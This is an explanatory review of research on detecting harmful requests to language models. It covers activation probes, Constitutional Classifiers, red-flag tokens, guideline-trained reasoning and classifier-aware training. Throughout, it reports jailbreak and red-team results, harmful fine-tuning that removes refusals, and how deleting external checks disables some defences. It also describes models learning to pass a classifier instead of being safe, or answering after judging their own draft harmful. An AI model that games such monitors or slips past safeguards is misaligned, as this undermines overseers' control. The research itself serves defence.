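Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and fitting the probe gave weights of 2 and −1 with an offset of −1. If the mustard gas request has activations of 1.5 and −0.5, the sum is 3 + 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, and σ turns that into a probability of 92%. If the mustard request has activations of −1 and 0.5, the sum is −3.5 and the probability is 3%. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of activations.

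Even so, a probe is much smaller than a guard model. The one in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) has 5,377 parameters, compared with eight billion for Llama Guard 3. On a public test set, the probe reached an F1 score of 86.9, while Llama Guard 3 reached 76.9. (F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, precision being the share of flags that are correct.) The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on the same kind of data as the test set and Llama Guard 3 was not. Results against other guard models are more mixed. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports an F1 of 82.7 for a small network that reads the activations of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. That is higher than Llama Guard 2 (71.8) but lower than WildGuard (84.4) and MD-Judge (86.7).

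A probe may also do well just by detecting alarming words, which harmful requests tend to contain. To check this, Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the safe and unsafe ones share alarming vocabulary. "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, and "How can I kill a person?" is not. On types of prompt they hadn't seen in training, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged between 29% and 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but weren't. So they detect more than vocabulary, but they still respond partly to how harmful a request sounds.

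### A signal that base models already have

A successful probe does not by itself prove that the model internalised the safety signal through refusal training. The probe also needs to be tried on a control model that has had no refusal training.

Tsatsos took the probes from four base models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's own chat model, and a reasoning model that another developer had made by fine-tuning the base model on a stronger model's output. The probes' AUROC on the successors differed from that on the base models by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on the other prompts.

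The later training changed the activations. The line from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35° in the successor models. But a probe only needs the two groups to stay on opposite sides of its boundary. A 35° turn by itself would preserve 82% of the distance between them (the cosine of 35°), and the reasoning models preserved between 88% and 98%.

Most of what these probes detect was therefore present before anyone taught the models to refuse. This makes sense, because a model that predicts text well has to distinguish text about condiments from text about chemical weapons. The experiment doesn't rule out that refusal training adds something, because a probe fitted to a base model can detect only what that model already represented, and one fitted to the chat model might detect more. But a probe's success on a chat model is weak evidence about what refusal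 training did to the model.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

If the harm signal comes first and refusal is added later, a chat model might represent the two separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. It compares activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the fixed markers that separate the request from the model's reply. The model has read the whole request by both points, but the markers strongly affect whether it refuses. Llama 3 refused 96% of a set of harmful requests with the markers and 59% without them.

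At each of the two tokens, the researchers computed one centre by averaging the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, and another by averaging those for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which centre was closer to the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused. At the end of the request, both kinds of mistake were mostly closer to the centre that matched whether the request was harmful. After the markers, the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

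This shows only that the activations correlate with harm, and the model might not use them. Zhao and colleagues tested for an effect by "steering", which means adding the difference between the two centres to the activations as the model runs. Steering a harmless request towards either the harmful centre or refusal could make the model refuse it, so the researchers couldn't tell the two directions apart from refusals alone. They therefore appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No", so that judging the prompt harmful would produce an agreeable word instead of one associated with refusing. Steering a harmless request in the harm direction switched the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it in the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

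They also fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harm reading at the end of the request hardly changed. This is what we'd expect if fine-tuning can change how a model uses a signal without changing the signal itself.

Zhao and colleagues then used this reading to build a safety classifier, Latent Guard. It flags a request whose activations, averaged over all layers, are closer to the harmful centre than to the harmless one. With only 200 examples to define the centres, it caught between 42% and 75% of the persuasion-based jailbreaks that had worked on the three models, while Llama Guard 3 caught at most 18%. On a different style of jailbreak against Qwen2, it caught 54% and Llama Guard 3 caught 91%. It also performed poorly on unfamiliar material. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations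 with chatbots, the Qwen2 version caught 34% of unsafe messages and Llama Guard 3 caught 47%. The Llama 2 version caught 73%, but it also flagged nearly two-thirds of the safe messages. The models may well represent many kinds of harm, but a detector finds only the kinds its examples cover. Adding 50 examples of sexual content raised the Qwen2 version's accuracy on that category of another dataset from 22% to 94%.

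Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, put these claims through a harder test, with 15 chat models and 38 detectors that read activations. They wanted to know whether a detector responds to the harm in a request or to the model's coming refusal. These are hard to separate because models mostly refuse harmful requests, so the researchers used prompts on which two models disagree. Take only the prompts that exactly one of models A and B refuses. Let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's detector picks out the prompts that A refused, and π_BA the same for B. Then compute

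Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If the two detectors score each prompt identically, Π is zero because any gain for the first is offset by an equal loss for the second. Π is positive if each detector follows its own model's refusals. Scoring prompts by each model's own probability of opening with a refusal gives a Π of 0.45 to 0.49.

The results support Zhao and colleagues on where the signals are. Readings at the end of the request were largely independent of what each model went on to do, while readings just before the reply tracked its decision. However, the end-of-request readings were disappointing for detecting harm. The test prompts were rewordings and jailbreak versions of known requests, and a classifier that only counts words ranked their harm better than the original Latent Guard did in every model. Better probes only matched a classifier trained on the same examples using off-the-shelf text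 embeddings.

Mishra and colleagues also compared the detectors with the models' own refusals. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused, so that a detector couldn't look better just by flagging more prompts. Detectors reading the activations at the end of the request caught fewer harmful prompts than the refusals did, but those reading just before the reply caught 44%, compared with 32% for refusals.

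That 12-point gain can come only from prompts that the researchers counted as answered. For example, if a detector misses a tenth of the prompts that the model refused, it loses 3.2 points and must catch about 22% of the answered prompts to reach 44%. The researchers identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they counted some replies as answers even though those replies hedged, left out the harmful part or declined in other words. The detector's true advantage over the model's behaviour is therefore smaller than 12 points.

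This result is a problem for using activations as an independent check, because the reading that detects harm best is also the one most closely tied to the model's decision to refuse. A jailbreak that makes refusal less likely will therefore tend to lower the reading too. But these detectors were meant to detect every kind of harm, in open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Latent Guard's original recipe used only 200 training examples. Anthropic's probes were built for a narrower task and trained on far more data.

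### Probes and retrained layers against separate classifiers

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues asked how much of a separate classifier's performance Anthropic could get from computation the guarded model already does. They looked only at prompts, and only at biological weapons. Claude models wrote about 70,000 training prompts, following a written description of permitted and forbidden content. Half were requests for weapons information and half were harmless. The researchers disguised many of the prompts with jailbreak formats, other languages or ciphers.

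They compared two kinds of classifier that share the guarded model's computation with four separate classifiers that they trained from smaller models. The separate classifiers needed roughly 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute to run as the guarded model.

One was the linear probe, in three versions that differ in how they combine tokens. The mean probe averages the activations over the whole prompt, which works badly when a long document contains a short dangerous passage. Suppose that 20 tokens out of 1,000 each have a weighted sum of 3, indicating harm, and the other 980 have −3. The average is −2.88, which gives a probability of about 5%. The moving-average probe scores each token separately and updates a running score by averaging it with the current token's score. Its output is the highest value the running score reaches. In the same document, the running score climbs from 5% to 92%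 within the first five tokens of the dangerous passage. The suffix probe appends a question about whether the text contains harmful biological information, then reads the activations at the question's last token, which should contain the information needed to answer it.

The other kind, the retrained-layer classifier, uses the guarded model's computation for all but the last layer or last few layers, then runs its own copy of the rest. The researchers trained this copy to complete the same appended question with "harmful" or "not". The guarded model still generates its replies with the original layers, so the classifier doesn't affect them. Cunningham and colleagues chose this design because training the guarded model itself as a classifier risked side effects on its other abilities and would have made it harder to patch.

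They also included an untrained baseline, in which they asked the guarded model the question and measured the probability it gave to "harmful". This baseline is the closest match to the claim that a safety-trained model needs no classifier, because it adds no training on examples of forbidden requests. They include it in their charts but don't discuss it in their written results.

The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised biology questions and 2,500 prompts that human attackers had written for an earlier study. The harmless ones included a benchmark of requests that only sound dangerous. The researchers scored the classifiers with log-space AUROC, a variant of AUROC that emphasizes low false-positive rates. Ordinary AUROC is the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate. False-positive rates between 0.1% and 1% take up less than a hundredth of that plot's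 width, so they barely affect the score. Log-space AUROC puts the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale and covers only 0.1% to 10%, which gives the rates between 0.1% and 1% half the weight in the score.

| Classifier | Illustrative running cost, as a share of the guarded model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than the 0.6% classifier |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
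| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Equal to the 25% classifier or slightly better |

The compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer are partly invented because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential, but the ranking by performance doesn't depend on them. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one. This suggests that the guarded model has computed nearly everything the classifier needs by its last layer, and that the classifier only has to learn what Anthropic counts as harmful.

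On data like the training set, the retrained-layer classifiers had much higher losses than fully trained classifiers that performed equally well in the main test. But they did better on unfamiliar disguises, apparently because they shared the computation of a larger model. The comparison may still be a little unfair to the small classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues note that longer training, or training on a larger model's outputs, could have improved them.

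### A probe for streaming responses

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., January 2026) describes a probe that follows the response as the guarded model writes it, whereas a probe that reads only the prompt must decide before the response exists. For each token, the probe computes a single weighted sum, z, of the activations from all layers. It averages z over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd token can't trigger a block. A harmful passage should keep z high for longer than one token. In live use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window because it requires storing only one number.

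Training such a probe is hard because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to score every token. For example, two responses might begin with the same harmless paragraph on the history of the chemical industry, after which one covers pesticide regulation and the other gives the recipe for mustard gas. Every token in the second exchange is labelled "harmful", including those in the opening. If training weights all tokens equally, the shared paragraph is labelled once as harmful and once as harmless, and the best the probe can do is predict a 50% chance of harm. It would then either stop the pesticide answer in its first paragraph or need a threshold so high that it missed real harm.

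Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by weighting the loss towards the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful. With z̄_t as the averaged score at token t, the weight of that token is

exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_s)

where the sum runs over all the scored tokens s in the exchange. (The full formula divides each score by a temperature, which they set to 1.) Suppose an exchange has just three scored positions, two in the opening with scores of −4 and one in the recipe with a score of 3. The weights come to about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. The probe has called the opening harmless in an exchange labelled "harmful", and it pays almost nothing for this. If the same three scores came from a harmless exchange, the final score would be a false alarm, and it would receive nearly all the weight:

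| Exchange with scores −4, −4 and 3 | Loss with equal weights | Loss with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Labelled harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

Equal weighting penalises the probe heavily for judging the opening correctly, and only mildly for an error that would cut off a legitimate answer. The weighted loss reverses this, which suits a streaming classifier because it has to detect the harmful passage only once but can cut off a harmless response with a single confident mistake. In the researchers' tests, the weighting and the 16-token averaging each reduced the attack success rate, and using both reduced it most.

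Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe, which read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, with two separate exchange classifiers. One was made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, and the other from a model about a third of Haiku's size. They set all three to block 0.1% of WildChat and ran them on about 7,000 exchanges in which human attackers had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these attackers had contributed to the classifiers' training data. The probe's attack success rate was about 1.4%, lower than the smaller classifier's and only slightly higher than the Haiku classifier's. Versions of the probe that read fewer layers did consistently worse. Refusals by the attacked model may have lowered the 1.4% figure, as they may with any attack success rate.

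The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. WildChat consists of general conversations, so a threshold that blocks 0.1% of them can block a larger share of requests from biologists and chemists. Tsatsos's probes had a similar weakness with prompts that only sounded harmful.

Both of Anthropic's comparisons used fixed sets of attacks that people had written against other defences. In the 2025 experiment, the attackers targeted Claude 3.5 models and had no access to the probes, which read an older model. An attacker who can see when a probe blocks a response can keep trying variations until one gets through. Cunningham and colleagues warned in 2025 that probes might hold up worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they depend on the same model the attacker is manipulating. These comparisons don't show whether the probes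 are as robust as a separate classifier or much less robust.

The fixed attacks in the 2025 test included 2,500 prompts written by human attackers. Each had obtained a harmful response from a safety-trained Claude model, according to the classifier that checked its output. Another Claude model's activations still contained enough information to separate many of these prompts from harmless ones. So a jailbreak can prevent a refusal without hiding the harm from a model's internal computation.

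Neither comparison tested whether more refusal training would make a model act on that information. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested this on a small scale by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on safe responses to WildJailbreak prompts. The share of its test-set responses that were unsafe fell from about 50% to 3%, but its score on the exam questions also fell. When they applied the weight change at partial strength, they found a gradual trade-off between safety and exam performance. They concluded that the safety-tuned weights should be used only for prompts that a detector has flagged.

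## Training a model to give its own verdict

If a model can recognise a request for mustard gas and still answer it, an obvious remedy is to train it to report or act on what it recognises. Three projects published in 2025 tried this. A fourth trained the guarded model to write responses that a separate classifier can judge with confidence. All four reported fewer harmful responses, mostly with little loss of usefulness, but most still rely on something outside the model to do the blocking.

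### Red flag tokens

*A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write a previously unused token from its vocabulary whenever its own response was harmful or about to become so. For harmful examples, the researchers disabled the model's refusals and collected 32 harmful responses to each request from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. For harmless examples, they used 5,000 ordinary instructions.

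The loss has three parts. For each harmful response, training picks a position i, usually near the start, and adds up

−log π(flag | x, y_<j)

for every position j from a small minimum offset up to i. Here x is the prompt and y_<j is the part of the response before position j. If the model gives the flag a probability of 1% at each of three positions, the loss is 13.8, and if it gives 90%, the loss is 0.3. The second part is a KL divergence that keeps the model's predictions after the flag close to what the original model would have predicted without one. The third does the same for harmless conversations.

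Because of the second part, the model learns to flag the mustard gas recipe and then keep writing it, and nothing in the loss trains it to stop. Xhonneux and colleagues assume that the company running the model watches for the flag token, blocks the response and removes the token from anything the user sees.

A developer can read the flag's probability instead of waiting for the model to write the flag. In the experiments, the researchers checked this probability at each token and counted a response as caught once the probability passed a threshold of 0.001 or 0.01, depending on the model. At a probability of 0.001, the model would write the flag only about once in a thousand tries. The researchers also describe adding a constant b to the flag's raw score, which multiplies its odds by e^b, so a b of about 6.9 would raise a probability of 0.001 to 50%. The developer can make the detector more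 sensitive by lowering the threshold or raising b.

They tested small chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families on 159 harmful prompts and counted either a refusal or a flag as a successful defence. Under the two attacks possible with ordinary API access, nearly every defence succeeded, and the models' scores on standard knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed. Results were mixed against attacks that tamper with the model's internals, although an attacker with that much access could ignore the flag. The harmless test set also had 159 prompts, so a single false alarm would be a rate of 0.6%. That makes the set too small to show whether the flag would meet the 0.1% limit that Anthropic set for its classifiers.

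An earlier method, *Refusal Tokens*, has the model begin each response with a token for either refusing or answering. That token shows whether the model is about to refuse, whereas the red flag is supposed to signal harm even when the model complies.

### Explicit safety signals

Li and Kim (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* that refusal training is weak because it teaches several things at once. They start from the *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, which treats refusal as a yes-or-no classification that the model learns implicitly. In their view, competing lessons about tone and phrasing dilute this classification, much as a reward model's score mixes harmfulness with politeness. They propose making the classification a separate task.

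They put a special token in front of the prompt and attach a small classification layer to its output, which labels the text benign or malicious. In fine-tuning, the total loss is

L = L_sft + λ · L_cls

where L_sft is the usual loss for predicting the response and L_cls is the cross-entropy of the label. The weight λ is 0.1 or 0.01, so that classification doesn't crowd out everything else. A model that is guessing has a classification loss of about 0.69, which at λ = 0.1 adds only 0.07 to the total. The fine-tuning data contain equal numbers of benign and malicious requests. For one of their two models, the Llama 2 base model with seven billion parameters, they also added the task to a further round of pretraining, with Llama Guard 3 supplying the labels.

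The model can attend to the special token's activations as it writes the response, so the verdict can influence the writing directly. Code outside the model also checks the label. If the label is malicious at the start, the code inserts "Sorry, I cannot fulfill your request because" and lets the model finish the sentence. If the label starts benign but turns malicious for a few steps in a row, the code inserts the same words at that point. When Li and Kim removed either this step or the rules for which tokens the classifier reads, attacks succeeded clearly more often.

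Some attacks succeeded as much as 93% of the time against the same Llama model fine-tuned on the same data without the extra task, but less than 1% of the time against their version. Rechecking the label often at first and then less and less kept the overhead of running the model below 20%. The effect on usefulness is harder to judge because they didn't evaluate the Llama version's helpfulness, as their training was too light to make it as helpful as Meta's own chat model. They report that the other model, a Mistral chat model, kept its performance on tests of conversation, mathematics and general knowledge. A model can score very well on safety by being unhelpful, so the drop from 93% would be stronger evidence if they had also measured the Llama version's helpfulness.

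### Sharing weights is not removing the classifier

Xhonneux and colleagues say their method differs from a classifier because the flag is part of the text the model reads as it continues. But in their experiments, the flag counts as a defence because code outside the model compares its probability with a threshold and can block the response. Used this way, the flag is a safety classifier, even though its probability comes from the guarded model's own weights.

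If the outside code were deleted, the red-flag model would give the user the mustard gas recipe, possibly with a stray token in the middle. Li and Kim's model would keep some protection, because the response can still draw on the special token's activations, but it would lose the refusals that the code inserts. A model that has simply learned to refuse would behave as before. Of the senses of "internalised" distinguished earlier, only learning to refuse makes the classifier unnecessary.

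Sharing weights saves the developer from running a second language model, but someone still has to collect labelled examples, choose the threshold and count the false positives. Unlike Anthropic's retrained-layer classifier, both methods also change the guarded model's weights, so they risk side effects on the model's other abilities.

As an intermediate approach, *BarrierSteer* (2026) trains classifiers on the model's activations and uses them, as the model writes, to push the activations towards a region they label safe. No response has to be thrown away, but the classifiers still have to run. The paper calls the same learned function a "classifier", "constraint" or "barrier function", depending on its role.

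### Reasoning from written guidelines

In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer the best candidate for a verdict that needs no outside code. They suspected that refusal-trained models contain more knowledge about harm than their answers show. To check, they sampled up to 128 responses to each jailbreak from a refusal-trained Llama model and counted the attack as a failure if even one response was safe. Attack success fell by an average of 60%. The test is generous because a model that refuses only 5% of the time will produce at least one refusal in 64 attempts about 96% of the time. Using that refusal would also require a classifier to find it. Still, the result shows that the model can often produce a safe response.

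Their training data come from GPT-4o, which received each harmful request together with written guidelines. These told it to reason in steps, give each step a safety score between 0 and 1, and check the scores before answering. One model then checked that the reasoning followed the guidelines, while Llama Guard 3 checked that the answer was a refusal, and the researchers discarded examples that failed. Finally, they removed the guidelines from the prompts and trained a base model to lower

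−log p(T, y | x)

where x is the request, T the reasoning and y the final answer. The model therefore has to produce the reasoning without seeing the guidelines. The larger of two training sets had 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 ordinary ones. In use, the system hides T and shows the user only y.

These are the attack success rates for models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, with ordinary refusal training on the same requests for comparison:

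| Test | 8B, refusal training | 8B, guidelines | 70B, refusal training | 70B, guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Average of four kinds of jailbreak | 61% | 16% | 69% | 15% |
| Persuasion, one of the four | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |
| Automated attack that revises its prompts | 96% | 68% | 94% | 58% |
| The same, with a new guideline in the prompt | 96% | 14% | 84% | 4% |

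The improvement is large, but persuasion still succeeds 38% of the time, so the defence isn't ready to be used alone. The last row is more encouraging because it suggests a developer could respond to a new attack by adding a sentence to the prompt. However, the researchers wrote the guideline they tested after studying the attacks that had worked. They also measured success mainly with Llama Guard 3, the model that had filtered their training data, so the trained model may miss some of the same harmful content that Llama Guard 3 misses.

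Average scores on coding, mathematics and tool use were two to three points higher with guideline training than with refusal training. In a separate comparison, guideline training lowered an existing Llama chat model's score on XSTest, where higher scores mean fewer needless refusals, from 95% to 92%. Persuasion still worked on that model 26% of the time, compared with 4% and 2% after two training methods that act on the model's activations.

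In their most informative experiment, Wang and colleagues added the parts of the guidelines one at a time. On one kind of jailbreak, a model with refusal training failed 31.5% of the time, and training it to reason lowered this only to 30%. Adding the safety scores lowered it to 11%, but in one example the model gave its own draft a score of 0.0, the worst possible, and then wrote the harmful answer anyway. Training the model to look back at its lowest score and base its answer on it fixed many such cases and lowered the failure rate to 4.5%. In effect, this taught the model to apply a threshold to its own scores. But the model does this by writing more text, so it can fail to apply the threshold, which is much less likely with a line of code that compares two numbers.

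Later work has mostly changed where the reasoning comes from. *AlphaAlign* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to draw out the model's own safety reasoning with little supervision, and *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) derives its guidelines from contrasting cases, so people don't have to write them. Training still often uses a classifier. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trains a model on its own responses to political prompts, after a guard model labels each response as refusing or complying. A developer using this method would need a classifier for training even if the finished model could run without one.

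### Boundary Guidance

In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2025) accept that the classifier will stay and ask how to train a model that has one. The usual approach is to penalise the model for responses that the classifier would block. They argue that this pushes responses to just under the classifier's blocking threshold, where it is least reliable.

Their argument is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose that a classifier's score t equals the true chance that a response is harmful, that showing a harmless response or blocking a harmful one is worth 1, and that either mistake costs 1. On average, showing the response is then worth 1 − 2t and blocking it 2t − 1. The better choice is worth 0.9 when t is 0.05 or 0.95, and nothing when t is 0.5. Ball and Haupt prove this for a wider class of values. If showing a response never becomes more valuable as t rises, blocking never becomes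 less valuable, and the threshold sits where the two are equal, then the whole system does worst at the threshold. They therefore reward the model with

R(x, y) = u(x, y) + |t(x, y) − 0.5|

where u is a helpfulness score from a reward model and t comes from Llama Guard 2. Unlike the usual penalty, the second term pays as much for an obviously harmful response as for an obviously safe one, because the classifier can handle either.

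They trained four chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks. GPT-4.1 then judged the finished system with the classifier in place. Average harm scores fell for every model, for example from 0.14 to 0.03 for the largest. Helpfulness rose significantly for two models and didn't change significantly for the others.

Results with other versions of the reward depended heavily on the classifier. Ball and Haupt tried rewarding the model for clearly unsafe responses to unsafe prompts, expecting these to be easier for the classifier to catch. The largest model's harm score rose to 0.27, because the model refused less and wrote more explicit answers, some of which the classifier missed. A model that relies on its classifier instead of refusing can therefore make the whole system more harmful. When they dropped u and replaced Llama Guard 2 with a two-billion-parameter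 classifier, the seven-billion-parameter model became less harmful, but its helpfulness score fell from 2.99 to 2.10.

A model trained against a classifier may learn to pass the classifier instead of learning to be safe. Ball and Haupt used a stronger model as judge to catch such cases, but they concede that training could still produce more of the harmful responses that a classifier labels safe with high confidence. They leave open what happens if a developer trains with one classifier and deploys another.

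*Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) tries to deal with this worry by comparing two scores. A classifier reads the model's activations and gives a safety score p_z, while an external evaluator reads the text and gives p_y. The reward is

1 − |p_z − p_y|

so a response that looks perfectly safe while the activations score 0.2 earns only 0.2. The paper gives a proof that, under certain assumptions, this reward rules out policies whose text looks safe while their activations don't. Agreement isn't the same as safety, though, since two scores of zero also earn the full reward. The method needs another reward for safe text, and it is only as good as the classifier reading the activations.

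### A response that turns harmful halfway

Suppose a user asks for a history of the chemical industry, and the response starts with dyes and fertiliser but later gives a working recipe for mustard gas. Ordinary refusal training is badly suited to preventing this because it acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argued.

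The red flag is better suited to this case because the model gives it a probability at every token. Xhonneux and colleagues ran a similar test, putting harmful requests after several turns of harmless chat. The flag's probability didn't drop, even in conversations approaching 2,000 tokens. But those conversations turned harmful with a new request, whereas in the chemical-industry example nothing in the request indicates the change. The training may also lead the model to flag harmless openings, because it trains the model to predict the flag at nearly every position up to i, including any harmless paragraph at the start of a harmful example. Anthropic's streaming probe had the same problem and needed a weighted loss to solve it.

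Li and Kim designed their rechecks for this situation. After the classifier labels a request benign, it uses only the last ten tokens of the response, though their activations carry some information about earlier text. In one test, they started with a question about cooking, injected harmful text at the tenth step and switched off the inserted refusals. Letting the response attend to the special token's activations changed how the model continued, and giving those activations more weight strengthened the effect.

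Ten tokens is still early, however, and the schedule that keeps the overhead below 20% eventually stops rechecking. If a recipe starts after the last check, the model gives no new verdict. During fine-tuning, the special token can also attend only to the request, not the response. The Mistral version had no extra pretraining, so its classifier apparently has to judge responses using what it learned from requests.

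Guideline reasoning happens before the visible answer, so the model has a chance to notice and refuse if it plans the recipe in its hidden reasoning. But the design doesn't require it to check again if the recipe first appears in the final answer. Boundary Guidance handles this case as well as its classifier does, because the classifier reads the completed response before the user sees it. The training itself probably adds little here, because it cut responses off at 96 tokens, which would barely cover the dyes.

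*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses the harm signal in a chat model's activations at the fixed marker just before its reply. The paper reports that inserting this marker again at any point in the response brings the signal back, so a system can halt a harmful response already under way. This is good evidence that the model can still detect harm midway through its response, but something outside the model has to insert the marker and stop the response.

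None of the four main projects tested its design against people who could see an attempt fail and try another. Their attacks came from existing collections or automated searches. The closest substitute is the automated attack on the guideline-trained models, which revises its prompts as it goes. It succeeded far more often than most of the fixed jailbreaks, so the near-zero rates for red flags and explicit signals might be much higher after a few weeks of attacks by determined people.

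## Refusal training with and without classifiers: the measurements

The most direct way to measure what a classifier adds to refusal training is to test the same model with and without one. Sharma and colleagues did this twice, and the classifiers made a large difference both times. The two tests are easy to confuse because, without classifiers, 14% of attacks succeeded in one test and the model blocked only 14% of attacks in the other.

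### Training data from a written constitution

Sharma and colleagues trained the classifiers on synthetic data. They started with a "constitution", which lists forbidden and allowed kinds of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and the allowed list includes the chemistry of baking and cleaning products.

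A helpful-only model, trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, then wrote requests in each category, with both harmful and harmless responses. Another model removed any accidental refusals. The researchers also added disguised copies, so the mustard gas request could appear in many wordings, languages and jailbreak formats, always labeled "harmful". Including examples from the allowed list improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%, probably because a classifier trained on examples of ordinary chemistry can use a lower threshold without blocking it.

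For chemical weapons, the researchers trained classifiers on the same data from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku: the base model, a helpful-only version, and a version trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. The base model made a better classifier than either of the others. The researchers suggest that a model with harmlessness training may have learned to treat all talk of explosives as harmful, while the constitution used here covers only chemical weapons. This is evidence against the idea that refusal training helps a model become a good classifier. But the helpful-only version also did worse than the base model, so chat training in general may be the cause.

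### The red-team test

The prompts in the first test came from a bug-bounty programme. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by prototype classifiers, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed the model answering all ten questions with at least half the detail a helpful-only model would give.

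This result can't show how much the classifiers contributed, because no comparable group attacked the same model without them. Sharma and colleagues therefore took a random 10% of the attackers' queries and ran them through four set-ups:

| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with harmlessness training | about 14% |
| The same model with an input classifier | 2% |
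| The same model with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Harmlessness training, which includes refusal training, stopped about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The two classifiers stopped about 27 of every 28 remaining attacks. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict for real use. A later version refused far less and had an even lower attack success rate on these prompts, but that result is less reliable because the attackers had never targeted that version.

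The prompts probably put the classifiers at a disadvantage, because the attackers wrote them to get past a system defended mainly by classifiers. Attackers who faced only the refusal-trained model could have concentrated on its weaknesses, and might have succeeded much more than 14% of the time.

### Why one baseline is 14% and the other 86%

For the second test, the researchers automatically combined known and new jailbreak techniques and applied them to ten questions about chemical weapons. They kept 5,681 attempts that used techniques missing from the classifiers' training data. A newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without classifiers, gave a harmful answer to 86% of them. With classifiers, the figure was 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*. No single technique got answers to all ten questions.

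The baseline was so much higher mainly because the researchers had discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. The first test didn't filter out such prompts. Sharma and colleagues think its baseline was low because attackers often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the safeguards. Even a full answer to the changed question might not contain much of what the original asked for.

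We can make the two tests roughly comparable by dividing the first test's results by 16%, the helpful-only model's rate. This assumes that any attack that succeeded against the refusal-trained model would also have succeeded against the helpful-only one.

| | First test, all prompts | First test, prompts that work on a helpful-only model | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness training only | 14% | about 88% | 86% |
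| With both classifiers | 0.5% | about 3% | 4.4% |

The close match is partly luck, because the tests used different questions, grading rules and model versions. But the two baselines are consistent, since harmlessness training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that could have worked in both tests.

The 86% also comes from a test set that contained only jailbreaks, all of which had already worked on a model with no harmlessness training. It is therefore not the share of people asking about chemical weapons whom Claude answered. It is also very weak evidence about how Claude responds to someone who simply asks for a mustard gas recipe, which is the case that refusal training handles best.

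The 4.4% comes from grading complete responses, but in live use the user would see the beginning of a response before the output classifier stopped it. In a check on 10,000 responses to these attacks, Sharma and colleagues cut each blocked response where the classifier would have stopped it and found that 117 already contained harmful information. That adds a little over one percentage point to the share of attacks that get something useful.

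### Training the model on successful attacks

Sharma and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments they fine-tuned the guarded model itself on attacks that had succeeded, but the training did not reliably generalise. For example, a model that had learned to refuse in ordinary text might not refuse in a coding task. This was one of their reasons for turning to classifiers.

This is the paper's closest test of refusal training as an alternative to classifiers, but the paper describes it in one sentence and gives no figures. The classifiers also learned from a large synthetic dataset that covered every category in the constitution, disguised in many ways, while the fine-tuned model learned from successful attacks. Refusal training might have generalised better with the classifiers' data.

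Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had already published a more detailed comparison in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*. They asked whether any defence could stop a model from helping someone build a bomb, which should be easier than stopping every kind of harm. They counted an attack as successful only if the response gave new, specific information that would let a middle-school student build a lethal device. People graded the responses, because a developer could have used an automated grader as the classifier and got a perfect score.

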